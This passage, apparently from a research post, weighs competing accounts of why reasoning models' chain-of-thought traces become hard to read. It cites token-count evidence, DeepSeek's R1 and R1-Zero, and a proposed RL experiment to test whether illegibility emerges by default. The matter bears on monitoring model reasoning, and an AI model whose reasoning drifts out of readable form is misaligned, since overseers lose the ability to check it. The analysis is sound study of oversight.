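The abbreviations do not save tokens, however. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and when 1a3orn wrote out the words in a 92-token passage, it shrank to 89 tokens. Some of the Chinese also contained a mistake that people make when they type by sound and pick the wrong character. 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating hurried human notes. The token counts are good evidence against efficient compression, at least in that passage. The text is also a milder parallel to Jose's finding, since it gets harder to read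 as it goes on without becoming garbled.

### Evidence that could settle it

nostalgebraist's main objection to Schoen is that his view seems to survive any result. If a model's traces are illegible, that is the default at work, and if they are readable, the developer must have intervened. Schoen makes a similar complaint in return: his opponents blame a new training fault each time an illegible model appears, and can do so only afterwards. Both complaints are fair as long as the evidence comes from finished models whose training is mostly secret.

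R1's readable traces refute the claim that any model trained on correct answers will end up producing illegible traces, but they don't refute Schoen, because DeepSeek took measures to keep R1 readable. R1-Zero would be a much better test, but someone with enough hardware would need to run the published weights and count the garbled traces separately from the bilingual ones.

A new training experiment would be better still. A team could take several copies of one base model, teach half of them to reason in clear prose, and leave the rest unchanged. It could then train every copy with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, sampling at a temperature of about 1 and saving versions throughout. Testing all the versions on the same server would show when each kind of illegible text appears. If Schoen is right, wording or meaning should drift in both halves given enough training.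 If nostalgebraist is right, the copies that began with clear prose can keep it. Adding a length penalty to a few copies from each half would show whether clipped shorthand has a separate cause.

The questions must be hard enough to need traces of about 10,000 tokens, or the experiment will miss decay late in the trace, as SPAR's did. Each setup also needs more than one run, because SPAR's results varied between similar settings and the team could not explain why.

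R1 and QwQ are old models by now, and no one appears to have published illegibility scores for open reasoning models released in 2026. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 open models, but they measured how well a weaker model could use the traces and did not count garbled text. 1a3orn has read hundreds of traces from several Chinese developers' models in ordinary use and found none that seemed random or unintelligible, and nostalgebraist reports much the same. Someone reading traces informally would notice if a model garbled a third of them, but could easily miss garbling that affected 1% of them or occurred only on the hardest questions.
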